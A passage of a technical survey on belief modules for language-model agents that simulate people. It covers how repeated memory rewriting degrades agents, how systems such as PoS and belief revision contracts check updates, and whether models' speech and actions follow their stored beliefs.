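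Chen and colleagues compared the model's beliefs with survey ratings people gave after the fires. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 for the six beliefs. The model was better at matching which beliefs tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.66 across the 15 pairs. Removing the pair scores or the link to earlier beliefs substantially reduced this agreement but left the correlations for single beliefs about the same. The graph therefore seems to add information about how beliefs combine.

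That structure is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, however. The correlation across pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.41 when the prompts described the resident in the third person instead of the first, and it was 0.40 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on intermediate actions stayed at 84.4% with the third-person prompt.

Another of their tests shows why good predictions don't prove that the beliefs are right. Because nobody labelled the beliefs in training, the model could learn "my home is in danger" backwards, with high values for people who felt safe, and predict actions equally well. Chen and colleagues prevent this by tying each belief to the language model's representations of "yes" and "no". When they removed the tie, one belief's correlation with the survey went from 0.41 to −0.33 and other correlations also turned negative, but predictions of actions stayed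 fairly stable. Predicting the final decision didn't require most of the beliefs, since a version with only two of them still got 90.4% right, though its accuracy on intermediate actions fell to 61.8%.

The learned graph can't replace a causal belief graph in the camera example. Its connections have no direction, so a strong link between "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured" doesn't show which belief would change if someone altered the other. In the printed formula, the pair scores depend only on the two beliefs, so the connections stay fixed while the probabilities change over time. The model also doesn't record the reasons for its beliefs. If officials sent an evacuation order to the wrong district and then withdrew it, the model would receive the withdrawal as one more observation, with no record of which beliefs depended on the order.

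## Checking each update before it is stored

The revision rules described so far depend on accurate inputs. In most agents, a language model turns new information into a belief, and in many it also decides how to revise the old belief. If the model makes a mistake, the agent stores it and treats it as known at the next step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe early errors that agents store as assumptions and later encounter again as apparent corroboration.

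Suppose an agent playing a resident reads that cameras cut theft in a car park, but the model stores "cameras cut burglary". When the council proposes cameras for the resident's street, the agent supports them because of a claim nobody made. Its own supportive remarks then enter its memory and look like a second reason. Merging duplicate arguments, as the Belief Engine does, can't fix this, because a single stored copy of the false belief is enough to influence the agent.

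### How rewriting spoils a memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the damage from repeated updates. They studied agents that write down lessons from finished tasks and keep revising them as they finish more. These lessons are mostly advice on how to do something, not claims about the world, but agents rewrite both in much the same way.

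In one test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions supplied, updating its memory after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 52.6% of them with that memory in its prompt. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from updating the memory one puzzle at a time.

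Picking puzzles that the model has just solved exaggerates the drop, since some of those successes were luck. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell by less, but still by a large amount, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

More capable agents had the same problem. Four models ran as coding agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete their own memories, and all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and fell to 68% by step 400. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point, rising from 40% to a peak of 58% before falling to 48%.

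Another experiment with GPT-5.4 helps to explain the decline, because it changed what the model could see and do during each update:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

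Banning rewriting gained only 6.8 points, although Zhang and colleagues call it the most damaging single step. Hiding the earlier lessons from the model gained another 20. This second gain almost directly measures the harm from using earlier errors as premises, since the model wrote better lessons when it couldn't build on its old ones. Letting the model delete lessons also helped a good deal.

The model made mistakes in the lessons by merging experiences from different kinds of task and by leaving out the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as the resident's agent left out the car park.

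### Checking a belief against its source

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and making summaries optional. Raw records also give a checker something to compare each new belief with. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks a language model several times whether the source supports a candidate fact, and stores the fact only if the average answer passes a threshold. Asking repeatedly reduces random errors, but it won't help if the model misreads the passage the same way every time.

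Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply the idea to agents that share a memory, where one agent reasons from another's notes. Their system holds each note in a staging area until it passes validation, and whether it allows an irreversible action depends on the status of the beliefs behind that action. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) mainly checks the form of each change while the agent is running, such as whether the change has a source and whether the entries it refers to exist. It uses separate checks of meaning only to train the agent.

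A checker also needs access to enough of the record. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) audited 400 memories that two existing systems had written. When the passages cited for a memory didn't support it, the wider history did about 60% of the time, so a checker limited to the citations would have rejected many supported memories. About a fifth of all the memories had no support even in the wider history, and the three models used as checkers rejected these inconsistently.

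### PoS, step by step

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoS (Progression of States), a system that checks each change to an agent's beliefs and monitors whether the agent is making progress. Separate calls to the same language model write the beliefs, check them and choose the actions.

The agent's belief starts with a record of entities, states and relations. In a household task, the entities might be a mug and a microwave, a state might be that the microwave is closed, and a relation might be that the mug is on the counter. Each state and relation has a source, a confidence and, where available, supporting evidence.

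PoS also keeps two lists alongside the record, one of things the agent still has to find out and one of things it still has to do. If the task is to heat the mug, the first list might contain "where is the mug?" and the second "the mug is still cold". PoS picks one item to focus on and keeps it until the agent has dealt with it. The agent uses the record, the lists and that item to choose its next action, without rereading its whole history.

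After each action, the agent writes a candidate update, and a second call, the Belief Sentinel, reviews everything the candidate adds or changes. It checks for conflicts within the belief, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the agent's observations contradict or don't support. On most tasks, it also runs a wider audit every eight steps. The Sentinel only reports possible problems to the agent, which compares them with the evidence, revises the update and stores it. An error can still get through if the agent wrongly dismisses a warning.

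An agent can have a perfectly consistent belief and still open the same drawer all afternoon. To catch this, PoS looks at the last eight updates and calculates a health score:

$$H=1-p\,\max(S,R).$$

Here $p$ is the share of items that have stayed open throughout, measured on whichever list has the larger share. $S$ is the share of updates that made no progress, and $R$ measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier state. PoS treats the agent as trapped when $H$ is 0.25 or lower. If every item has stayed open and six of the eight updates made no progress, $H$ is exactly 0.25. If the agent has closed half the items on each list, $H$ can't fall below 0.5, so PoS doesn't treat it as trapped.

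PoS adds an instruction to the prompt that depends on whether the agent is standing still, going round in a cycle, or changing parts of the record that don't matter to the current item. In one case, the agent was diagnosing a slow inventory service and couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for its database or busy with its own processing. It kept searching the logs. At step 22, PoS added an instruction to stop repeating the same searches and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. After three more unproductive actions, the agent checked processor activity, revised its belief, and gave the correct diagnosis at step 27. Luo and colleagues point out that the processor readings didn't settle the exact type of fault on their own.

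### What the consistency check adds

Luo and colleagues tested PoS on 134 household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), 525 tasks such as checking invoices and updating stock records (LOCA-Bench), 103 software failures (RCA-100) and 604 medical cases (ClinDiag). Each cell below gives the success rates (%) of Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, in that order.

| Benchmark | Raw history | PoS | PoS without the consistency check | PoS without trap detection |
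|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 / 81.3 / 93.3 | 88.8 / 94.0 / 97.0 | 73.9 / 91.8 / 94.8 | 73.1 / 88.8 / 92.5 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 / 69.7 / 62.9 | 56.4 / 74.3 / 70.9 | 44.6 / 67.4 / 62.7 | 48.2 / 69.5 / 65.7 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 / 36.9 / 32.0 | 38.8 / 51.5 / 49.5 | 31.1 / 48.5 / 47.6 | 34.0 / 46.6 / 42.7 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 / 49.2 / 46.9 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 52.2 | 44.5 / 54.5 / 51.5 | 42.4 / 50.8 / 48.5 |

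PoS did best on every benchmark with every model, and it also beat four other ways of managing an agent's history. On LOCA-Bench, explicit beliefs without the consistency check did about as well as giving the model its raw history: 44.57% against 43.62% with Qwen3.7-Plus, 67.43% against 69.71% with Kimi-K3, and 62.67% against 62.86% with GLM-5.3. This version still had trap detection, which the raw-history setup lacked. Explicit beliefs therefore clearly helped on LOCA-Bench only with the consistency check.

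On the other three benchmarks, unchecked beliefs still beat the raw history, and on the medical cases removing the check reduced the number of correct diagnoses by only two to four out of 604. Luo and colleagues suggest that the check matters more when an agent has to reconcile changing states over many steps. The medical result fits this, since asking about a patient's test results doesn't change them. Luo and colleagues removed the check and trap detection one at a time but never together, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gain comes from explicit beliefs alone.

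A consistent belief can also be wrong. In many of the incorrect medical diagnoses, the agent had received the right information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. The Sentinel is the same model as the agent, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

The check could also do harm when the agent simulates a person. The Sentinel would probably flag a resident's sincere but conflicting beliefs, and the agent might then remove the conflict, so a designer would need a way to mark such conflicts as part of the person.

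### The price of checking, and cheaper beliefs

Luo and colleagues report accuracy and token use for the software failures with Qwen3.7-Plus. Accuracy rose from 24.27% to 38.83%, which is 15 more correct diagnoses out of 103. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, rose roughly fivefold, from about 356,000 to 1.8 million per case. Writing and checking beliefs used most of these, with the Sentinel alone using 822,000. Removing the consistency check reduced the total by 36% but resulted in eight fewer correct diagnoses.

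A correct diagnosis here must name both the faulty component and the type of fault. PoS was no better than the raw history at finding the component (68.0% against 68.9%), so its advantage came from naming the type. Luo and colleagues also did not test the simplest way to use the extra tokens, which would be to run the raw-history agent five times and take its most common answer.

*ABBEL* (2025) uses explicit beliefs to save tokens. The agent keeps a short description of its beliefs in ordinary language. After each action, the model rewrites the description from the old version, the action and the new observation. The model can't see anything earlier, so a fact that one rewrite leaves out is lost unless the agent comes across it again. This resembles the updating method that did worst in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although ABBEL's beliefs concern a single task in progress and have less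 time to decay.

*PABU* avoids some of this risk. The model predicts which stage of the task it has reached and decides whether to keep each new observation. It doesn't summarise the observations it keeps, so their wording doesn't degrade, but it loses the ones it discards. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks in a suite of eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system trained on the same examples. It took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for a different earlier system.

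The belief format accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test on ALFWorld, a small model trained on full histories succeeded 48.5% of the time. Training it on better-chosen actions, still with full histories, raised this to 84.5%, and switching from histories to PABU's beliefs raised it to 90.0%. The switch to beliefs also halved the text the model had to read, though the model wrote about 70% more.

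Neither system has a separate step for catching a false belief. That may be acceptable for a household task where the agent soon finds out that the mug isn't in the cupboard. A resident rarely gets to test its opinions this way, so an error could last for the whole simulation.

### Changing a belief only when evidence is attached

PoS relies on a language model to judge whether the evidence supports a change. In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026), the designer instead specifies in advance which kinds of evidence can change a belief and by how much. An ordinary program, called the router, stores the agent's probabilities for a fixed list of hypotheses. The language models can exchange arguments, but only the router can change these probabilities.

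A contract contains triggers, each paired with a calculation, an order of priority for the triggers, and a fallback. A trigger might be "a valid record contradicts the claim", where a record could be a signed output from a tool or a passage retrieved from an approved source. When messages arrive, the router validates any records they contain and finds the highest-priority trigger they satisfy. It then applies that trigger's calculation and logs which records justified the change. If no trigger fires, it applies the fallback. The log therefore provides the kind of reasons that truth maintenance needs.

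In Alqithami's example, an agent gives a news claim a 0.6 probability of being true. Another agent says, without citing anything, that everyone agrees it is false. The fallback moves the probability towards 0.5, to 0.59. Later a valid citation contradicts the claim. The contract divides the odds by four, which lowers the probability to 0.26, and the agent now considers the claim false.

The fallback replaces the probability $b(h)$ of each of $n$ hypotheses with

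$$b'(h)=(1-\lambda)\,b(h)+\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the example. This shrinks the difference between any two hypotheses by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so their order can't change. The highest probability can't rise either, because it is always at least $1/n$ and the formula moves it towards $1/n$. Messages without valid evidence therefore can't change which hypothesis the agent favours or make it more confident. Alqithami proves this for every fallback that has those two properties. It follows that a group of such agents can't talk itself into a confident false consensus that it didn't already have.

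The proof assumes that every trigger requires valid evidence, the list of hypotheses stays fixed, and the router carries out the contract faithfully. "Valid" means that a record is authentic and has the right form, so a genuine council report with wrong figures would pass. The guarantee covers the stored probabilities but does not ensure that they are accurate. An agent that starts out wrong will stay wrong until suitable evidence arrives.

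Two problems can keep beliefs from lasting. The first is drift. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an agent that is 90% sure of something will be only 64% sure after ten rounds of empty talk. This drift is predictable, and setting $\lambda$ to zero stops it. The second problem is repetition. Alqithami notes that rejecting old records doesn't stop anyone from reusing a recent one. If someone sends the same citation three times in the example, the probability falls from 0.59 to 0.26, then 0.08, then 0.02. To prevent this, the router would need a list of the evidence it has already counted.

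### When good evidence has the wrong form

A contract only covers evidence that its designer anticipated. Suppose a resident gives cameras a 0.2 probability of cutting burglary, and the contract accepts council statistics and signed fact-checks. A neighbour then describes how burglars emptied her house in full view of a working camera. That is some evidence that cameras don't work, but it matches no trigger, so the router applies the fallback. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the fallback raises the probability to 0.23, so the agent moves slightly in favour of cameras after hearing evidence against them.

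Alqithami suggests adding a low-priority "surprise clause" for valid evidence that fits no other trigger. This clause can safely do no more than leave the belief unchanged or weaken it, because the contract has no rule for interpreting the evidence. Someone still has to read the log and write a new trigger.

Overly strict triggers have a similar effect. Alqithami measured it in a simulation with 25 agents and five pieces of evidence. Most agents began by favouring the wrong answer, and each piece of evidence had a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. When the contract required three pieces with the same label, 91.53% of agents ended up right, compared with only 51.05% when it required all five. The chance that all five labels are correct is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so in most runs the agents received mostly good evidence but couldn't use it. The three-piece contract was no more accurate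 than a program that counted all the evidence without a contract, because a majority of five is always at least three.

Tests with language models show the same trade-off. On 3,000 questions from a peer-pressure benchmark, GPT-4o answered 72.4% correctly alone and 69.8% after hearing from others and reflecting. None of the messages contained valid evidence, so the contract blocked all 697 changes of answer. These included 327 changes from correct to incorrect and 249 from incorrect to correct. Because GPT-4o's original answers all stood, the final score was necessarily 72.4%.

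In another test, which did allow evidence, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, judged 200 scientific claims as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. It got 49.0% right alone and 61.5% with retrieved passages. When it also read messages from a supposed majority that disagreed with it, accuracy fell to 33.5%. The contract raised this to 53.0%, mostly by falling back on the model's first answer. A version that accepted the same evidence but fell back on the majority-influenced answer scored 29.5%. The improvement over the model's first answers was too small to rule out chance, and 20 of the 51 changes that the contract admitted led to or confirmed a wrong answer.

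This test also included 77 claims for which the correct answer was that there wasn't enough information, and the evidence for that answer came in a form the contract couldn't accept. The contract accepted only passages that the labelling program had marked as supporting or contradicting a claim. An agent that had wrongly called a claim "supported" could read every relevant passage, find that none of them settled the question, and still be blocked from changing its answer to "not enough information".

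Real residents sometimes give way to confident neighbours, and researchers who simulate people with agents may want to study this. A designer could add a trigger that lets a neighbour's unsupported opinion change the agent's beliefs, but Alqithami's guarantee against persuasion without evidence would then no longer cover the agent.

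## Making speech and action follow the stored belief

A contract such as Alqithami's can protect the probabilities in an agent's store, but other agents see only what the language model writes and does. Suppose a resident's store gives cameras a 0.2 probability of cutting burglary. The resident may still sign a petition for cameras if that number has little effect on the model's choice. The belief would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, even if the program had updated it correctly.

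### Four ways to connect belief and behaviour

The simplest way to make an agent's speech and actions follow its stored beliefs is to paste the beliefs into the prompt as text. This works with any model, and the text can include reasons, such as "nobody will tell us who sees the footage". But the prompt also contains the persona and the conversation so far, and nothing fixes how much each of them influences the output.

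A designer can instead turn the belief into an instruction, as the Belief Engine does with ten instructions on how strongly to argue. This leaves less for the model to infer, but it is coarse. If the ten instructions cover equal parts of the scale, each spans 0.2, so a resident who softens from −0.58 to −0.42 keeps the same instruction.

Beliefs can also influence which arguments the program retrieves for the generator. In the Belief Engine, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues retrieve arguments for each side in proportion to how many are in memory, whatever the agent's stance. If retrieval followed the stance, an opponent of cameras would mostly retrieve arguments against them, which would reinforce its position. But retrieving in proportion to memory means the arguments can conflict with the instruction. For example, a resident with six starting arguments for cameras (strength 0.8, anchoring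 0.2) and four later ones against (strength 0.9, uptake 0.6) has a stance of −0.40, so the instruction is to oppose cameras, but three of every five retrieved arguments support them. In the 500 debates that tested the Belief Engine's parts, switching retrieval on or off had no clear effect on how far apart the agents finished, so the instruction probably influences them more than the retrieved arguments do.

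Ordinary code can choose the agent's action from the belief record. Suppose cameras would cost each household £10 a year and save it £30 if they cut burglary. If $p$ is the probability that they cut burglary, a resident who cares only about money should vote for them when $30p>10$, or when $p$ is above one third. With a stored probability of 0.2, the program votes no, and the language model only has to explain the vote.

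Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, provide some evidence for this approach. They had three open models play repeated two-player games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity word game. They used probes on the models' internal states to read their beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. Choosing the best action for those beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. Beliefs written into the prompt affected the models' actions more than the internal ones did, but neither consistently led to higher payoffs.

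These games have known payoffs, but a designer would have to invent most of the payoffs for a simulated resident. A formula also can't produce conversation, which is most of what simulated residents do.

### The belief-box study

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested the effect of stating an agent's beliefs in its prompt. Each agent has a "belief box", a list of propositions with strengths from 1 to 5. According to the prompt, an agent should argue tentatively for a belief of strength 1 and not mind whether others agree, but be deeply committed to a belief of strength 5 and challenge opposing views. A separate open-mindedness setting runs from 1, for dismissing opposing arguments, to 5, for which the text reads "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance."

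Bilgin and colleagues describe belief change with the equation

$$v'=v+\lambda a,$$

where $v$ is the old strength, $a$ is the force of the argument and $\lambda$ is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. No program calculates this sum during a debate. A prompt asks the model to reassess the strength, so the equation describes the intended behaviour but doesn't enforce it.

The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, all now old. One tested the open-mindedness setting by giving an agent one side's argument in an ethics case, showing it the other side's, and asking whether it changed its stance. All three models changed more often at higher settings. This is weak evidence, because the text for level 5 practically dictates the answer. The prompt for this test also had no belief box.

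On a personality questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Phi-4's open-mindedness score rose with each level, from 2.67 to 56.00. Llama's score peaked at level 3 and GPT-4o-mini's at level 4, so a designer can't assume that raising the level always makes an agent more open-minded.

In the persuasion test, the target agent had an open-mindedness of 5 and held the losing side's view in one of 46 ethics cases at strength 5. Another agent, the persuader, argued for the winning side over four rounds. The persuader's belief box contained the winning view, the losing view or nothing. With all three models, persuaders that held the winning view at strength 5 weakened the target's belief more than those that held it at strength 1. Persuaders that held the losing view more strongly were less effective with Llama and GPT-4o-mini, but slightly more effective with Phi-4.

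Bilgin and colleagues conclude that agents argue better for what they believe. But the text for strength 5 also includes an instruction to advocate passionately, and the text for strength 1 an instruction not to defend the view strongly. These instructions about effort could produce the same result. Some evidence for this is that, with Llama, persuaders with empty boxes did worse than persuaders that weakly believed the opposite of what they were arguing, which is hard to explain if belief is what makes an agent persuasive.

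The last debates tested peer pressure. The target started with the correct answer to a factual multiple-choice question, or the winning view in an ethics case, and faced opponents who all held the same wrong answer or losing view. The table shows how often the target changed its belief. The figures for factual questions cover 100 questions, each run five times.

| Model | Factual, 1 opponent | Factual, 3 | Ethics, 1 | Ethics, 2 | Ethics, 3 | Ethics, 4 |
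|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Bilgin and colleagues interpret the results on both sets of questions as support for peer pressure and write that larger groups had more influence, but only Phi-4 clearly gave way more to larger groups, and only on the ethics cases. On the factual questions, all three models changed their minds less often against three opponents than against one, and the drop was statistically significant for Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini. On the ethics cases, Llama changed its mind least often against four opponents. The study also had no run without opponents, so nobody knows how often the models would have changed their answers anyway.

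GPT-4o-mini hardly moved in any of these debates, although it was prompted to accept opposing arguments. It was also the most reluctant model in the yes-or-no test of open-mindedness. But the prompts were contradictory, because every target also had a belief strength of 5, which meant it should defend its view firmly. GPT-4o-mini may have followed the instruction to defend its view, and Phi-4 the instruction to accept opposing arguments. A designer who gives an agent both settings can't know in advance which one it will follow.

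Bilgin and colleagues also trained small programs to predict the new belief strength from an agent's words. The best was off by an average of 0.63 points on the five-point scale. They didn't compare it with a program that always predicts no change. Such a program might have done well, since many targets kept their beliefs.

### Whether text expresses the assigned stance

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues tested whether the generator's text matched the Belief Engine's stance. For each of ten propositions, they set the stance to 21 values between −1 and +1 and had GPT-4o-mini write three responses at each value. GPT-5.4-mini scored the responses on the same scale without seeing the assigned stance. The scores had a correlation of 0.959 with the assigned stances and differed from them by 0.14 on average. Raising the stance by 1 raised the score by about 0.93, so the text was slightly milder than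 intended.

This shows that the model can follow the instruction, but the conditions were easy. The prompts contained no earlier conversation or retrieved arguments, whereas an agent in a debate has just read its opponent's case. The judge was another model from the same company as the writer, and Yang, Flechtner and colleagues did not test whether human readers would agree with its judgments.

The Belief Engine was also compared with two systems that rely on prompts to update beliefs. In one, agents reconsidered their stance after every message from the opponent, and in the other they also received retrieved arguments. Each system ran 50 debates on five topics, with the agents starting at +0.75 and −0.75, and the same judge scored all the text. The final gap between the two agents averaged 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with prompted self-updating and 1.02 with self-updating plus retrieval.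 The Belief Engine's gap was the smallest on every topic, but with only five topics, a result at least this one-sided has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring by luck.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better. If cameras do cut burglary and two residents starting at +0.75 and −0.75 meet at zero, one of them has moved away from the truth. If the real residents would have kept disagreeing, this convergence makes the simulation less realistic. The gap also depends on the researcher's settings. With an uptake of zero, both stored stances would stay where they started, 1.5 apart.

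The gap between two agents' beliefs can be a misleading measure, as an earlier set of Belief Engine debates shows. In three debates on libertarianism between GPT-5.4-mini agents, the agent that began at +0.75 ended at −0.36 on average, and the one that began at −0.75 ended at +0.40. The gap halved because the agents swapped sides. The Belief Engine's advantage over the prompted systems is that it lists the arguments behind each change, which the size of the gap doesn't measure.

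### When models act against their stated beliefs

A language model without a belief module can state one belief and act on another. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, then showed them a prediction market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that puts the probability of an event at 60% when the market puts it at 40% should bet that the event will happen. The models bet on the side their own beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

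Most of the models could place correct bets on artificial problems such as a coin toss, so they understood the task. Seeing the market's odds doesn't explain why they bet against their stated beliefs either, because a model that averages its own 60% with the market's 40% should bet less, but still on the same side. Their bets also stayed fairly stable when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, so the bets weren't random, even though they didn't follow the stated beliefs.

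Newer models do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used 16 prompts per case to ask for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then tested whether one number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

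For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Pal and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect the age of their models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

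But a model that acts on its own beliefs won't necessarily act on someone else's. If it consistently judges that cameras work, it could be harder to make it act like a resident who doubts them. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested both cases with the Trust Game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* In this game, one player decides how much of $10 to send to another, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. They asked models how traits such as age and education affect the amount people send, then had the models play 50 different people.

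The table gives the rank correlation between the beliefs and the models' play, where 1 means the same order. The last column shows how well the model followed slightly altered beliefs that the researchers put in the prompt.

| Model | No beliefs in prompt | Model's own beliefs | Slightly altered beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
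| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Restating a model's own beliefs made both Llama models more consistent, but none of the three models followed the altered beliefs well. The altered beliefs are more like those in a belief module, which has to store a particular person's views even when they differ from the model's own. However, these are old models, and the beliefs were about how groups of people behave, so a resident's opinion of cameras may be easier to impose.

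### Where the belief gets lost

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that a model's written reasoning matters more than the facts it can report. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it.

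They also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to check which move it favoured and whether it could answer six questions about its surroundings. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the favoured move (2.1%) came with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

Replacing the reasoning had a much larger effect. Okcu and colleagues took part of the model's reasoning from one situation and pasted it into another where the model had made a different move. On average, the model then gave the move from the pasted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move.

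*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found the same pattern with agents that decide whether to move log files, some of which are locked. Changing the history from "locked" to "unlocked" while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two of more than 100 pairs for each model. Editing only the sentences about the lock in the model's reasoning changed the model's internal readout of the file's status, but altered the decision in only one pair. The rest of the reasoning still supported the old decision.

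A designer should supply the stored belief before the model starts to reason. In the grid task, the favoured move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so a belief supplied later might change the agent's account of the situation without changing what it did.

### Testing whether the module governs behaviour

Researchers can test whether speech and action follow the stored belief by changing only the module. They need to measure both what the agent says, such as its open answer about cameras, scored by a judge that can't see the store, and what it chooses, such as its £10 vote. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ask for a model's belief and its decision in separate conversations, so that stating the belief can't influence the decision. The same precaution makes sense here. Each condition also needs many runs, because the generator's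 output varies.

**Edit one belief.** Suppose researchers change the resident's stance on cameras from −0.6 to +0.6. They can measure how far the agent's words follow with

$$f=\frac{\text{change in expressed stance}}{\text{change in stored stance}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the agent's words fully follow the edit, and 0 means that the edit had no effect. The Belief Engine's figure of 0.93 is this kind of measurement, taken without a conversation that could interfere. The resident's views on unrelated subjects, such as parking, should stay the same. Raising the stored probability from 0.2 to 0.5 should change the resident's vote because it crosses the threshold of one third, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 should not. An agent that switches in both cases is reacting to the edit without using the number properly.

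**Deleting the belief** should return the agent to the model's default view, which researchers can measure with an empty module. Deletion differs from storing a stance of zero, which instructs the agent to be neutral. If deletion changes nothing, the belief may already match the model's default, or the persona or memory may also contain it. Researchers should therefore choose a belief that differs from the default and remove any copies. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) selects useful memories in a similar way, by comparing a model's behaviour with a memory, without it and with an altered version.

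**Swap the modules.** Researchers exchange the stores of two agents and leave their personas and memories in place. Suppose a shopkeeper has a stored stance of +0.7 and a renter one of −0.6. Here are invented results for what they express:

| | Shopkeeper's module (+0.7) | Renter's module (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's persona | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Renter's persona | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Before the swap, the agents express +0.6 and −0.5, close to their stored stances, so the modules appear to work. But changing only the module moves the expressed stance by 0.7, and changing only the persona moves it by 0.4, so more than a third of the original difference of 1.1 came from the personas. Neither Bilgin and colleagues nor Yang, Flechtner and colleagues swapped belief stores this way.

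Yamin and colleagues test whether the truth helps predict a model's decision even after accounting for the probability the model states. If it does, the decision reflects information that the stated probability leaves out. Researchers could also check factual beliefs this way, using the stored probability instead of the stated one. If agents with the same stored probability act correctly more often than it can explain, information in the generator, beyond the stored belief, is affecting their choices.

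**A control with the belief in the prompt.** An agent could pass all of these tests with one sentence in its prompt. The control agent has no module, but every prompt includes the same belief in plain words, such as "You think there is a 20% chance that cameras cut burglary." When researchers edit, delete or swap the module's belief, they make the same change to the sentence. If the control agent follows its belief equally well, the module does not improve how well the agent follows its belief, and its value must come from how it updates beliefs and records the reasons. Researchers should also test an unrelated sentence of the same length, because extra text alone can change what an agent does. In Okcu and colleagues' grid task, a neutral sentence changed the favoured move 9.6% of the time.

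The belief box is little more than a restated belief with a strength attached, so it can't outperform this control by much. The Belief Engine might not outperform it on expressed stance either, since its instruction restates the stance in every prompt and its retrieved arguments made no clear difference to the final gap. A system that chooses votes in code should outperform the control wherever the number would not have affected the language model's vote.

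## Testing whether beliefs hold across prompts and scenarios

A test of persistence has to use readouts, the beliefs that an agent's words and choices express, and collect them under conditions that differ in ways that shouldn't affect the belief. Reading the store twice isn't enough, because a stance of −0.6 in a database will stay −0.6 until a program changes it, however erratically the agent behaves. Editing and swapping stores shows whether the module affects the output, but an agent could pass those tests in one setting and express a different belief in the next.

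### What to vary

The table lists changes that give a resident who opposes street cameras no new evidence about them.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Should the city put cameras on this street?" or "Would you back street cameras here?" |
| Question order | Cameras before parking, or after |
| Answer format | A rating from 1 to 7, a yes or no, or a paragraph |
| Language | English or Spanish |
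| Scenario | A public meeting, a phone survey or a chat over the fence |
| Conversation partner | A supporter or an opponent, neither of whom gives any reasons |
| Unrelated context | No earlier text, or fifty pages about gardening |
| Session | The same conversation, or a new one with the store intact |
| Underlying model | The same module attached to a different generator |

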